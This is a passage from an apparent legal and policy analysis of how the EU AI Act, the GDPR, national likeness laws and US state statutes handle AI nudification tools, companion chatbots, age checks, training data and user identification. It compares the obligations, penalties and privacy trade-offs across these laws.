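The word "reproducible" matters to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which already block prompts for nude or sexual pictures of real people. Koever notes that users can get around these blocks. One such picture after a thousand attempts probably doesn't make a system unlawful. But if a researcher publishes a trick that works every time, the outcome is reproducible and the provider has a report of misuse, so it has to fix the problem.

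"Reasonable" and "reliably" are in some tension. No filter catches everything, so a court could treat each failure as proof that the filter was unreliable, or accept that the provider did what anyone could reasonably expect. The wording seems to favour the second reading, because it refers to reasonable measures and adds a duty to correct failures, which would be pointless if every failure were already a breach.

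The duty to correct misuse also brings back some of the monitoring that the EU otherwise avoids. Providers must notice misuse before they can correct it, so they have a reason to examine outputs and take complaints from the people depicted, and they can do both without knowing users' names.

The regulation is more specific about safeguards in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. These mention refusal training, misuse tracking and means of demonstrating consent, none of which appear in Article 5. Recitals are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. A provider that ignores them takes a risk, though it may be able to show that other measures work equally well.

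On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how it applies and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The guidelines will supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices. Providers must therefore comply with the ban while the guidelines are still in draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

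The ban also applies to open-source systems. Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version, according to Koever.

### Deployers, private users and retouching

Paragraph 1a has a separate rule for deployers, who breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency is liable under this rule if it uses an image tool to make a nude of its client's model without her agreement, but not if the tool produces one unexpectedly.

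The student is not liable under it either, even if he typed the request deliberately, because he is acting privately. The GDPR also exempts purely personal activities, though he would lose that exemption if he made the picture public. So the two EU laws that regulate the provider most closely hardly apply to the student.

Criminal law has to deal with the user instead. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize creating or altering sexually explicit images of someone without consent and then making them accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply. An image the user keeps on his phone would not be covered, and even one he sends to three friends might not be. Germany plans to punish the creation of such images as well, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Regeln für KI-Entwickler*.

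Paragraph 1b exempts some editing from point (ba). An AI system does not "manipulate" material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown. The exemption seems meant for ordinary retouching, such as software that brightens a nude photograph.

The wording is unclear for face swaps. If an app places the classmate's face on the body of a performer in an existing pornographic video, it exposes nothing new and leaves the activity unchanged, so on a literal reading the provider could claim the exemption. A regulator could respond that the app generates a new image of the classmate, and that paragraph 1b limits only the meaning of manipulation. The regulator's reading is surely better, since the literal one would permit one of the oldest forms of sexual deepfake.

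### Fines that shrink with the company

A company that breaches the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage limit is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

This rule is meant to protect start-ups from ruinous fines, but it suits a ban on nudification apps poorly because their makers are often small. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million faces a maximum fine of €70,000. The maximum for xAI or Google is far larger than any penalty in the Chinese measures. For the dedicated apps, losing access to the market is probably a greater threat than a fine. Peters (2026) reports in *Perversapps* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable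 two days after the ban began.

### Personal data in training

The classmate's photo may have entered a training set long before the student uploaded it. The AI Act mostly leaves the use of personal data in training to the GDPR, though it requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is one of six possible bases, and the others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and the provider's legitimate interests.

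A company that collects pictures from millions of websites can't realistically ask everyone in them for consent, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this works for AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

A regulator first asks whether the company pursues a lawful, clearly defined and real interest. Building a conversational assistant can qualify. The company must then show that it could not reach the same goal with less personal data or none. Finally, the regulator weighs the company's interest against the rights of the people in the data, including what they could reasonably expect. The classmate might expect her friends to see a picture on a public profile without expecting a company to train a model on it. A company can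 strengthen its case by removing identifying details, respecting websites' requests not to be copied, or letting people opt out without giving a reason.

This test resembles the one that China's Supreme People's Court gave its judges. The EU and China differ less on training data than on how they treat users, and both often leave it to the person in a public photo to object.

The GDPR has stricter rules for special categories of data, such as data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. The most relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

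Biometric data belong to these categories when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely. A photo of a face becomes biometric data in this sense only when software measures the face to recognise the person, which an image generator need not do. But a wheelchair or a religious pendant in a photo can reveal other sensitive facts, and scraped text often mentions people's illnesses and love affairs.

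In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set. Applied strictly, this would make large-scale scraping very hard to justify. Opinion 28/2024 did not resolve this problem because it did not cover special categories of data.

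The AI Act now has its own narrow exception, Article 4a, which lets providers use special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not do. Providers must restrict access to the data, may not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception does not permit training on the same data for other purposes.

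If a company relies on legitimate interests, the classmate can object under Article 21 of the GDPR on grounds relating to her own situation. The company must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling reasons that outweigh hers. She can also demand erasure under Article 17, for example after a successful objection or if the company never had a legal basis.

Her photo is easy to delete from a stored dataset, but its influence is much harder to remove from a finished model because training has spread whatever the model learned from it across many parameters. Whether she has any claim against the model itself depends on whether it still contains personal data. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about individuals from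 it, or obtain such data through prompts, by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

If a provider trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order remedies up to erasing the dataset or the model itself. A company that adopts someone else's model is expected to check whether the developer broke the law. But if the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. This gives providers a strong incentive to argue that their models are anonymous.

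More recent developments have made that argument somewhat easier. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on whether the recipient has reasonable means of working out who the people are. The law firm Freshfields reports that the EDPB has since built this approach into draft guidelines on anonymisation. The Board has also drafted guidelines on web scraping for AI.

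In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR itself, in a bill separate from the AI Act amendments. The bill would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and would narrow the definition of personal data. The Board supported parts of the reform but "advised quite strongly" against changing that definition, according to Captain Compliance's *EDPB draft guidelines on anonymization and AI web scraping spotlight re-identification risks*. A narrower definition would weaken the basis of the European approach, because people's rights to object and to erasure apply only to personal data.

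The GDPR applies to what a model generates as well as to its training. A realistic fake of the classmate is information about her, even if what it shows is false. The Board has backed a joint statement in which 61 authorities around the world expressed concern about AI images of identifiable people made without their knowledge or consent (EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*).

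### Logs for high-risk systems, marks for everyone's output

The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in recruitment, education, essential services, policing and border control. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically, so that people can find out when it went wrong. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

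Even these logs are mainly about the system. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must show when the system was used, which database it searched, what input led to a match and which of the operator's staff checked the result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the high-risk duties will not apply to the areas listed above until 2 December 2027. An ordinary image generator or chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone might abuse it.

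For those services, the GDPR limits how long a provider may keep prompts and uploaded photos that it can connect with a person, but it doesn't specify a number of days. The provider must choose a period that its purpose justifies, tell users what it is, and delete or anonymise the data when it ends. Investigating abuse is a legitimate purpose, and a provider could reasonably keep a suspended account's records for longer than an ordinary user's. It could hardly justify keeping everyone's prompts indefinitely in case one of them becomes evidence. The EU in effect sets a maximum period, unlike the six-month minimum that China sets in one situation.

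Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, audio and video, the nearest EU equivalent to China's hidden label. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. A grace period for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 ended on 2 December, the day the nudification ban began. According to Jarovsky, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, again with a lower limit for smaller companies.

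The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. An app that undresses someone in a photo alters the photo substantially, so the exception does not cover it, but the ban already forbids such an app.

The European mark required by Article 50 need not include a user's name, an account number or a reference that would lead to either. If the picture of the classmate reaches her head teacher, a detector could show that it is artificial, which may matter a great deal to the classmate, but not that the student made it. Article 50 separately requires deployers to disclose deepfakes to viewers, but this duty does not apply to the student because he is a private user.

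### A right in one's own image

Many European countries also protect people's likenesses through national law. Section 22 of Germany's 1907 statute permits people to distribute or publicly display a portrait only with the consent of the person shown. For ten years after that person's death, the relatives must consent instead. The main exceptions concern matters of public interest, such as pictures of contemporary events.

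The German right is much wider than the AI Act's ban in one respect, because it also covers pictures that aren't sexual. The classmate could object to a realistic fake of herself being arrested or advertising a product. But section 22 covers only distribution and display, so it doesn't stop the student from making a picture and keeping it. The planned criminal offence would close this gap for sexual images.

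In 2025 the Danish government proposed a right against deepfakes that would let people object when others publish realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. It would include exceptions for satire and parody and last until fifty years after death. Like the German statute, the proposal gives the depicted person a claim without requiring AI providers to register their users.

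To sue the person who spread the picture, the classmate has to know who he is. At a school, she may well find out from the group chat. If the picture came from a stranger with a throwaway email address, she may have a good claim against him but be unable to identify him, which leaves her with the provider and whichever platform hosts the image.

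## US states: duties tied to children, sexual images and likeness

American state legislatures usually act after someone has been harmed, such as when a teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, or when schoolboys use an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. They then regulate the kind of product involved. None of the state laws described here requires providers of general chatbots or image generators to learn every user's name, but several require them to find out which users are children.

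### The case for acting on one harm at a time

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law on 28 October 2026, she shared a letter from a California mother whose sixteen-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. LaCasse quotes her as saying the law would protect children "from being coached by AI chatbots on how to hurt themselves". Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, had argued that lawmakers could not "look New York parents in the eyes any longer" without acting, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

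State attorneys general are making similar arguments in court without waiting for the new statutes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, followed in November with a $2.035 billion suit against the company "for endangering kids and lying to parents", according to his department's release (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*).

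Laws that target a single harm are easier to agree on because legislators can name the victim and the product. New York's Assembly passed its bill unanimously, and California's Senate passed its own by 39 votes to 0. In principle, a narrow law can also protect children without reducing the privacy of adults who use AI for unrelated tasks, such as drafting letters. Narrow laws on children are safer politically too, because the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI mainly where it is "unrelated to child safety", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026).

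A rule about companionship can end up covering nearly every large model, because the same assistant may help with homework and talk with a lonely teenager.

### New York: a check before the chatbot gets friendly

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition covers ChatGPT as well as virtual girlfriend apps.

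The provider may not offer "unsafe" features to a user in the state unless it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor. The twelve features range from the plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm, to things popular chatbots routinely do, such as flattering users and expressing personal opinions. Another is using health or personal information that the user supplied more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session, which would rule out much of the memory function many assistants now have.

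A provider can therefore remove these features for everyone or check everyone's age. The exemptions for customer service, research and technical help apply only to chatbots that cannot respond on other subjects, so most general assistants do not qualify.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that says it is sorry when a child mentions a dead grandfather has arguably implied that it feels something. The attorney general can clarify this through regulations. Until then, a provider facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation will probably choose an assistant that sounds rather cold.

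The provider must offer a choice of age-assurance methods, including one that works without government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. The methods must reasonably guard against circumvention, and the provider may use the information only to determine age.

In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected that mandatory age checks in an earlier version of the bill contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still defines a covered minor as someone the provider actually knows to be under eighteen. The drafting is awkward, but the two rules can work together. The law separately makes the age check a condition of offering the features at all, so a provider that avoids this knowledge by never asking is still in breach. The knowledge standard seems to matter after the check, when a fifteen-year-old has passed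 a reasonable one as an adult and the provider has no reason to know better.

### California: check ages or treat adults as children

From 1 January 2027, California's SB 1119 requires a provider of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to give all users the protections meant for children, according to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT.

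The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever the provider intended. Eichen and Leong think it will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots too (*Adam's Law*, 2026).

The default settings make the second option, protecting everyone, unappealing to adults, even though it spares them from proving their age. From July 2027, a child's account must have memory between conversations and push notifications turned off, and must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A provider that chooses to protect everyone must also apply them to adults until it has actual knowledge that a particular user is not a child. The time limits would be too short for someone who works with a chatbot. Large providers will therefore presumably check ages, or exclude children altogether, which also requires checking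 ages.

Providers that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot and take reasonable measures against a long list of behaviours, including simulating romantic interest and claiming to be conscious. If they determine that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, they must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. China's rule on emergency contacts has a similar purpose, but California's gives the provider an alternative to telling the family, which matters if the family is the source of the danger.

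Independent audits of these measures begin by 2029, but providers with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need one before 2032. The delay saves start-ups considerable expense, but a small companion app may be no safer for a child than a large one.

### The birthday on the phone

To determine ages, California relies first on the system under the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which passed in 2025 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Newsom signed an amendment to the Act, AB 1856, on the same day as Adam's Law. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) contains the amended text.

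When a mother sets up a phone for her fourteen-year-old son, the operating system must require her to enter his age or date of birth. When he downloads and opens a chatbot app, its developer must request his age bracket from the operating system or the app store. The four brackets are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. The signal sent to the developer doesn't include his name or birthday, and nobody may share it for purposes that the Act does not require. Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats it as knowing that he is a minor, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. For phones and computers set up before 2027, the operating system provider has until July 2027 to offer a way to enter the user's age.

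This approach shares little personal data. One company learns the boy's age, and each app receives only his age bracket. If twenty apps checked his age separately, twenty companies could handle images of his face or passport.

However, the Act does not require anyone to check the date. A teenager who sets up his own phone can claim to be thirty. If the developer already has other "clear and convincing" information about his age, such as the age he gave when he created his account, it must use that information. Otherwise, it can generally rely on the signal. EFF, a digital rights group, considers the Act unconstitutional but acknowledges that the Act does not itself require age verification.

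The signal covers apps, but many people open chatbots in a web browser. An earlier version of AB 1856 would have extended the system to online services, but legislators removed that part. Where no signal can establish the user's age, Adam's Law requires the provider to have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, a standard taken from California's 2024 social media law. Eichen and Leong explain that the attorney general's proposed regulations would allow facial age estimation, government ID or cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but would not accept a user's own statement.

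An app can treat a user as an adult because of an unchecked birthday typed in during device setup, while the same company's website may require that user to show their face to a camera. California may have a good reason to trust a parent setting up a phone more than a child clicking a box, but the Act provides no way to tell which of them typed the date. Operating systems whose licences let anyone copy, modify and redistribute them, which would include most versions of Linux, don't have to provide the age signal, and their users would presumably face the website's standard too.

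### Twelve laws on companion chatbots

On 1 September 2026, before the governors of New York and California signed these laws, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared the statutes of twelve states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

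All twelve require the provider to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to help. Both duties apply to adults as well as children, so a provider can fulfil them without knowing anyone's age or name. However, detecting suicidal thoughts requires software to examine what users write, even if they would prefer to keep those thoughts private.

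The states differ in which products they cover. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover essentially any system that simulates human conversation. The others mostly cover systems that have human-like features and sustain a relationship across conversations. All except Hawaii exempt business chatbots or other narrow uses, such as a character in a video game.

The states also differ in how much a provider must find out about users' ages. In most, a provider owes someone the extra protections for minors only if it knows that the person is under age or has good reason to know it. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia requires them only to the extent justified by the risk of users reaching sexually explicit features. Connecticut instead forbids offering minors a companion that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.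 This is closer to the European approach because it depends on what the product can do.

A company that operates nationally could build twelve versions of its chatbot or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August, and Tobey and colleagues expect them to influence how other states read similar wording. The number of laws will probably grow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

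### Minnesota's ban and Texas's consent rule

None of this does much for the classmate in the photo. For her, Minnesota and Texas have chosen quite different solutions.

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* has applied since 1 August 2026. It prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting people use it to "nudify" an image, or from nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service. The law covers an image or video of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not show, if it is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body belongs to the person depicted.

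That wording handles face swaps better than the EU's. If an app puts the classmate's face on a performer's body, the result shows intimate parts that her own photo did not, and viewers may well believe they are hers. But the Minnesota law covers only images and video, so it doesn't apply to a sexual audio recording that imitates her voice.

Minnesota's ban on services that make artificial nudes applies even when the person depicted consents. A woman who wants such an image of herself can't lawfully get one from a service that does all the work for her. This is the ban's main drawback, but it also keeps the law simple, because the provider never has to establish whether the person in the photo agreed. The law exempts tools that demand real skill from the user, which leaves ordinary photo editors alone but means a skilled abuser can still use one. xAI has challenged the law in court.

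Texas allows commercial websites and apps for creating sexual images of recognisable real people, but sets conditions. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, in force since September 2025, requires the company to verify that the user is at least eighteen, by digital identification, government ID or a commercially reasonable method based on transactional data. The company must also "ensure" that the person used as the source is at least eighteen and has consented to the use of their face and body.

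The duty to the depicted person is stronger than China's on-screen prompt because the company itself must make sure she consented, though the law doesn't specify how. If the nineteen-year-old student opens such a tool, he will pass the age check, so his classmate's protection depends on how the company checks whether she agreed.

The penalties fit the duty to obtain consent poorly. A court may impose up to $10,000 for each day that a company breaches the age-verification requirements, $10,000 each time it unlawfully keeps identifying information, and up to $250,000 more if minors gain access as a result. The penalty clause mentions the section on consent but sets no amount for failing to obtain it. A company that checked every user's ID but didn't get consent from the women in the photos could argue that the maximum penalty is zero. A court might well reject that argument, but the legislature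 could have prevented it by adding a line that set an amount.

Texas also exempts companies that prohibit such images in their terms and take technological steps to limit them, such as filtering. This excuses most mainstream image generators from both the age check and the consent rule. The steps must be "affirmative", but the law sets no standard for how well they must work. A company whose filter failed in a foreseeable and reproducible way could apparently still claim the exemption in Texas, while in Europe it would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable and adequate.

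HB 581 amends a statute that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The US Supreme Court upheld that requirement in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in 2025.

### Voices, contracts and face scans

Musicians and actors have obtained separate laws, since a convincing copy threatens their income as well as their dignity. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice to the personal characteristics the state protects. Under the bill text in Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a person is liable for making someone's voice or likeness available to the public if they know the use is unauthorised. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the Act covers imitations as well as recordings, and a violation is also a misdemeanour.

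The Act also makes a company liable for distributing software if it knows the use is unauthorised and the software's "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice or likeness (Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*). This covers an app that imitates one famous singer, but arguably not a general voice cloner that copies any voice the user uploads, because it isn't designed to produce a particular individual's voice. The Act also does not clearly cover a fraudster who clones a man's voice to send a message to the man's mother, because the fraudster makes nothing available to the public, although fraud is already a crime.

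Under California's AB 2602, a contract clause that lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate the terms. The law is aimed at cases such as an actor who agrees to a day's filming and later finds that the contract licensed his face for every sequel. Its companion, AB 1836, requires consent from the rights holders before anyone uses a dead performer's replica in a film or recording, with exceptions for satire and news, among others. Both laws have applied since January 2025. WashU Law's list of state AI statutes also includes laws on replica contracts or likeness in New York, Illinois and Montana.

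The most important state law for training data is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which long predates generative AI. It forbids private companies from collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of someone's face geometry unless they first explain in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and obtain the person's written release. This is much stricter than Europe's balancing test or the Chinese court's default for public photos.

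The Act applies to a much smaller range of data, though. It excludes photographs themselves, so copying the classmate's picture into a training set is not enough to bring a developer under it. Courts have nevertheless allowed claims over face scans that software derived from photographs. A developer that measures faces to sort or label its training pictures therefore runs a risk that it might avoid by using the same pictures without measuring them. Voice cloning is a harder case. The software usually computes a numerical description of how a speaker sounds, and whether that is a "voiceprint" may depend on whether it could identify the speaker.

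### Records to delete and records to keep

Several of these laws require companies to keep less data about their users, where China would require more. New York requires providers to delete age data immediately, and Texas penalizes companies that keep identifying information after an age check. If the police later ask a Texas company who made the classmate's picture, the company should no longer have the identity document that the student showed. Illinois requires companies to destroy biometric data once it has served its purpose, and in any case within three years of the person's last contact with the company.

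Pending bills have similar aims. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, combines age assurance with restrictions on training and limits on collecting or sharing data.

New York's twelve-hour rule prohibits features that use old information in conversation, but it does not require companies to erase that information. The rule is narrower than Hochul suggested when she said that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. California's default against memory has the same limit, because a chatbot that can't recall last week's conversation may still run on servers that store it. Adam's Law separately forbids providers to sell children's data or use it for purposes outside a list of necessary ones.

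Adam's Law also has the clearest record-keeping duty of these statutes. If a provider has notified a parent of an imminent risk, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years and may not delete the child's account during that time. Grieving parents need those records to find out what happened, and a company facing a lawsuit would have a reason to destroy them. But the rule also prevents a girl who recovers from a crisis at fifteen from having the records deleted until she is eighteen.

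A provider may also be able to avoid part of this duty by offering the helpline in a crisis instead of notifying a parent. On a literal reading, it then need not preserve anything unless it later learns of serious harm.

California's rules on marking AI content do not require the user's name. Under duties that were due to begin in August 2026, large developers must embed their own name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier in generated images, video and audio. They must also offer a free detection tool, whose results may not include users' personal data. The identifier resembles China's reference number, but the rules do not require a log linking it to an account.

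### Who can sue

The statutes differ a great deal in what a breach costs and who can bring the case.

| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty or remedy | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Chatbot providers | $25,000 per violation, plus damages and return of profits | Attorney general |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbot providers | $5,000 per child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional; actual damages | Public prosecutors; a harmed child or parent |
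| California AB 1043 | Operating systems, app stores, app developers | $2,500 per child for each negligent violation, $7,500 if intentional | Attorney general |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | Owners of nudification services; advertisers | $500,000 per access, download or use; triple damages, plus punitive damages | Attorney general; depicted person |
| Texas HB 581 | Companies offering sexual image tools | $10,000 per day or retained record; $250,000 more if minors gain access | Attorney general |
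| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Publishers of unauthorised replicas; makers of dedicated tools | Damages, injunction, criminal penalty | Person imitated, or in some cases a record company; prosecutors |
| California AB 2602 | Companies contracting with performers | The clause is unenforceable | Performer can contest the clause |
| California AB 1836 | Users of dead performers' replicas | $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater | Rights holders |
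| Illinois biometric act | Private companies | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 if intentional or reckless | Any person aggrieved |

The last column matters most for the classmate. In Minnesota she can sue the service herself without knowing which boy used it. In Texas she depends on the attorney general to act under HB 581. The Illinois figures are much smaller than Minnesota's, but a company that scanned a million faces could face a million claims, and no official has to decide to bring the case. A 2024 amendment limits each person to a single recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

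Families in California have a narrower right to sue. They can sue over the chatbot's design and safety measures only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. They can't sue under Adam's Law merely because the provider failed to check a user's age.

### The federal rules

Congress has passed one significant law on these images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including artificial ones that viewers could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. In April 2026, an Ohio defendant became the first to plead guilty under the act to publishing AI forgeries, according to Bloomberg Law.

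Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Email services and internet access providers are exempt. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this rule since May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation.

The 48-hour rule covers hosting, so it does little about an image service that only sends the file to the student. The classmate also has to find the picture before she can report it, and she can't sue for damages under the Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let victims sue the people who make such images for up to $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with assault, stalking or harassment, but the House had not acted on it by June. A separate federal law already requires providers to report CSAM they become aware of.

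The federal government has spent a year trying to restrict state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel state law. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were regulating AI increasingly often six months after the order.

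Congress could override state laws, and a bipartisan House draft in June proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state protections for minors, rules for deployers and users, and laws that apply to everyone. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants federal law to set only a minimum, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

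Most of these statutes would probably survive under either version. Adam's Law requires audits and incident reporting, but it protects minors. The laws on nudification and likeness largely fall outside the three areas.

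## The case against identifying users and keeping their records

Civil-liberties groups, many data protection authorities and some legal scholars think a provider should know as little as possible about its users, even if officials are honest and companies are careful. Many people now ask a chatbot questions they wouldn't ask a doctor or a spouse, so a record of who asked what would be among the most revealing files anyone could keep on them. People who know about the record may ask less, and thieves, litigants and governments will want it. Rules meant for children also force providers to check adults, some of whom have no identity documents.

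EFF objects to mandatory age checks as well as real-name requirements. Its article *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* calls age-verification mandates "a censorship and surveillance nightmare".

### Questions people might not ask

The legal scholar Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for people's freedom to read and think unobserved while they work out what they believe. A boy who wonders whether he is gay, or a nurse who suspects her hospital of fraud, may want an answer before telling anyone about the question.

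People do bring such matters to chatbots. In a court brief against handing over users' chats, OpenAI (2025) listed intimate letters, immigration status, personal finances and investigative journalism among the things people discuss with ChatGPT. OpenAI had its own reasons for stressing this, but its published research on usage also suggests it. About 5.7 percent of consumer messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care, which came to more than 140 million a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT was handling roughly 2.5 billion messages a day.

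The best evidence that people hold back when they feel watched comes from the period around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, over a 32-month period spanning the news. Visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on how he measured the drop, even though reading the articles is legal.

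Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 Google search terms for sensitivity, then compared search volumes in eleven countries before and after the Snowden revelations. Searches fell for terms that the raters thought might get someone into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for terms that were sensitive only for personal reasons.

Neither study involved a chatbot or an identity check. Wikipedia's readers changed their beliefs about who was watching between May and July 2013, but they did not become easier to identify. A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues comes closer. Its 239 participants talked about their lives with an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that software ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed no human was involved reported less fear of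 disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

Identification seems likely to discourage some questions, but nobody can say how many without a direct test. Researchers could run one by requiring randomly chosen chatbot users to verify their names and comparing their questions with those of other users.

People use chatbots heavily even where they must register. Doubao, for example, has a huge audience in China. Defenders of identity checks can cite this, but audience size doesn't show which questions those users decided not to ask.

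Most of OpenAI's users had paid nothing as of February 2026, when it reported about 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users. The defenders' argument that many users have already given the provider a payment card, which usually leads to a name, therefore applies only to a small minority. Those subscribers also chose to give their details, and they can go back to a free account for questions they would rather not have linked to their card.

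The better reply is that victims have privacy too. The student's classmate never agreed to the fake nude, which exposes her far more than an identity check exposes him. Fear of such pictures may also silence people, since a girl who has seen what happened to a classmate may take down her own photos and stop posting.

I think the two interests conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different functions.

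Asking about a rash puts nobody else at risk, but uploading a photo of somebody else might. A provider could ask more only of users who upload such photos.

### Stored identities and stored chats

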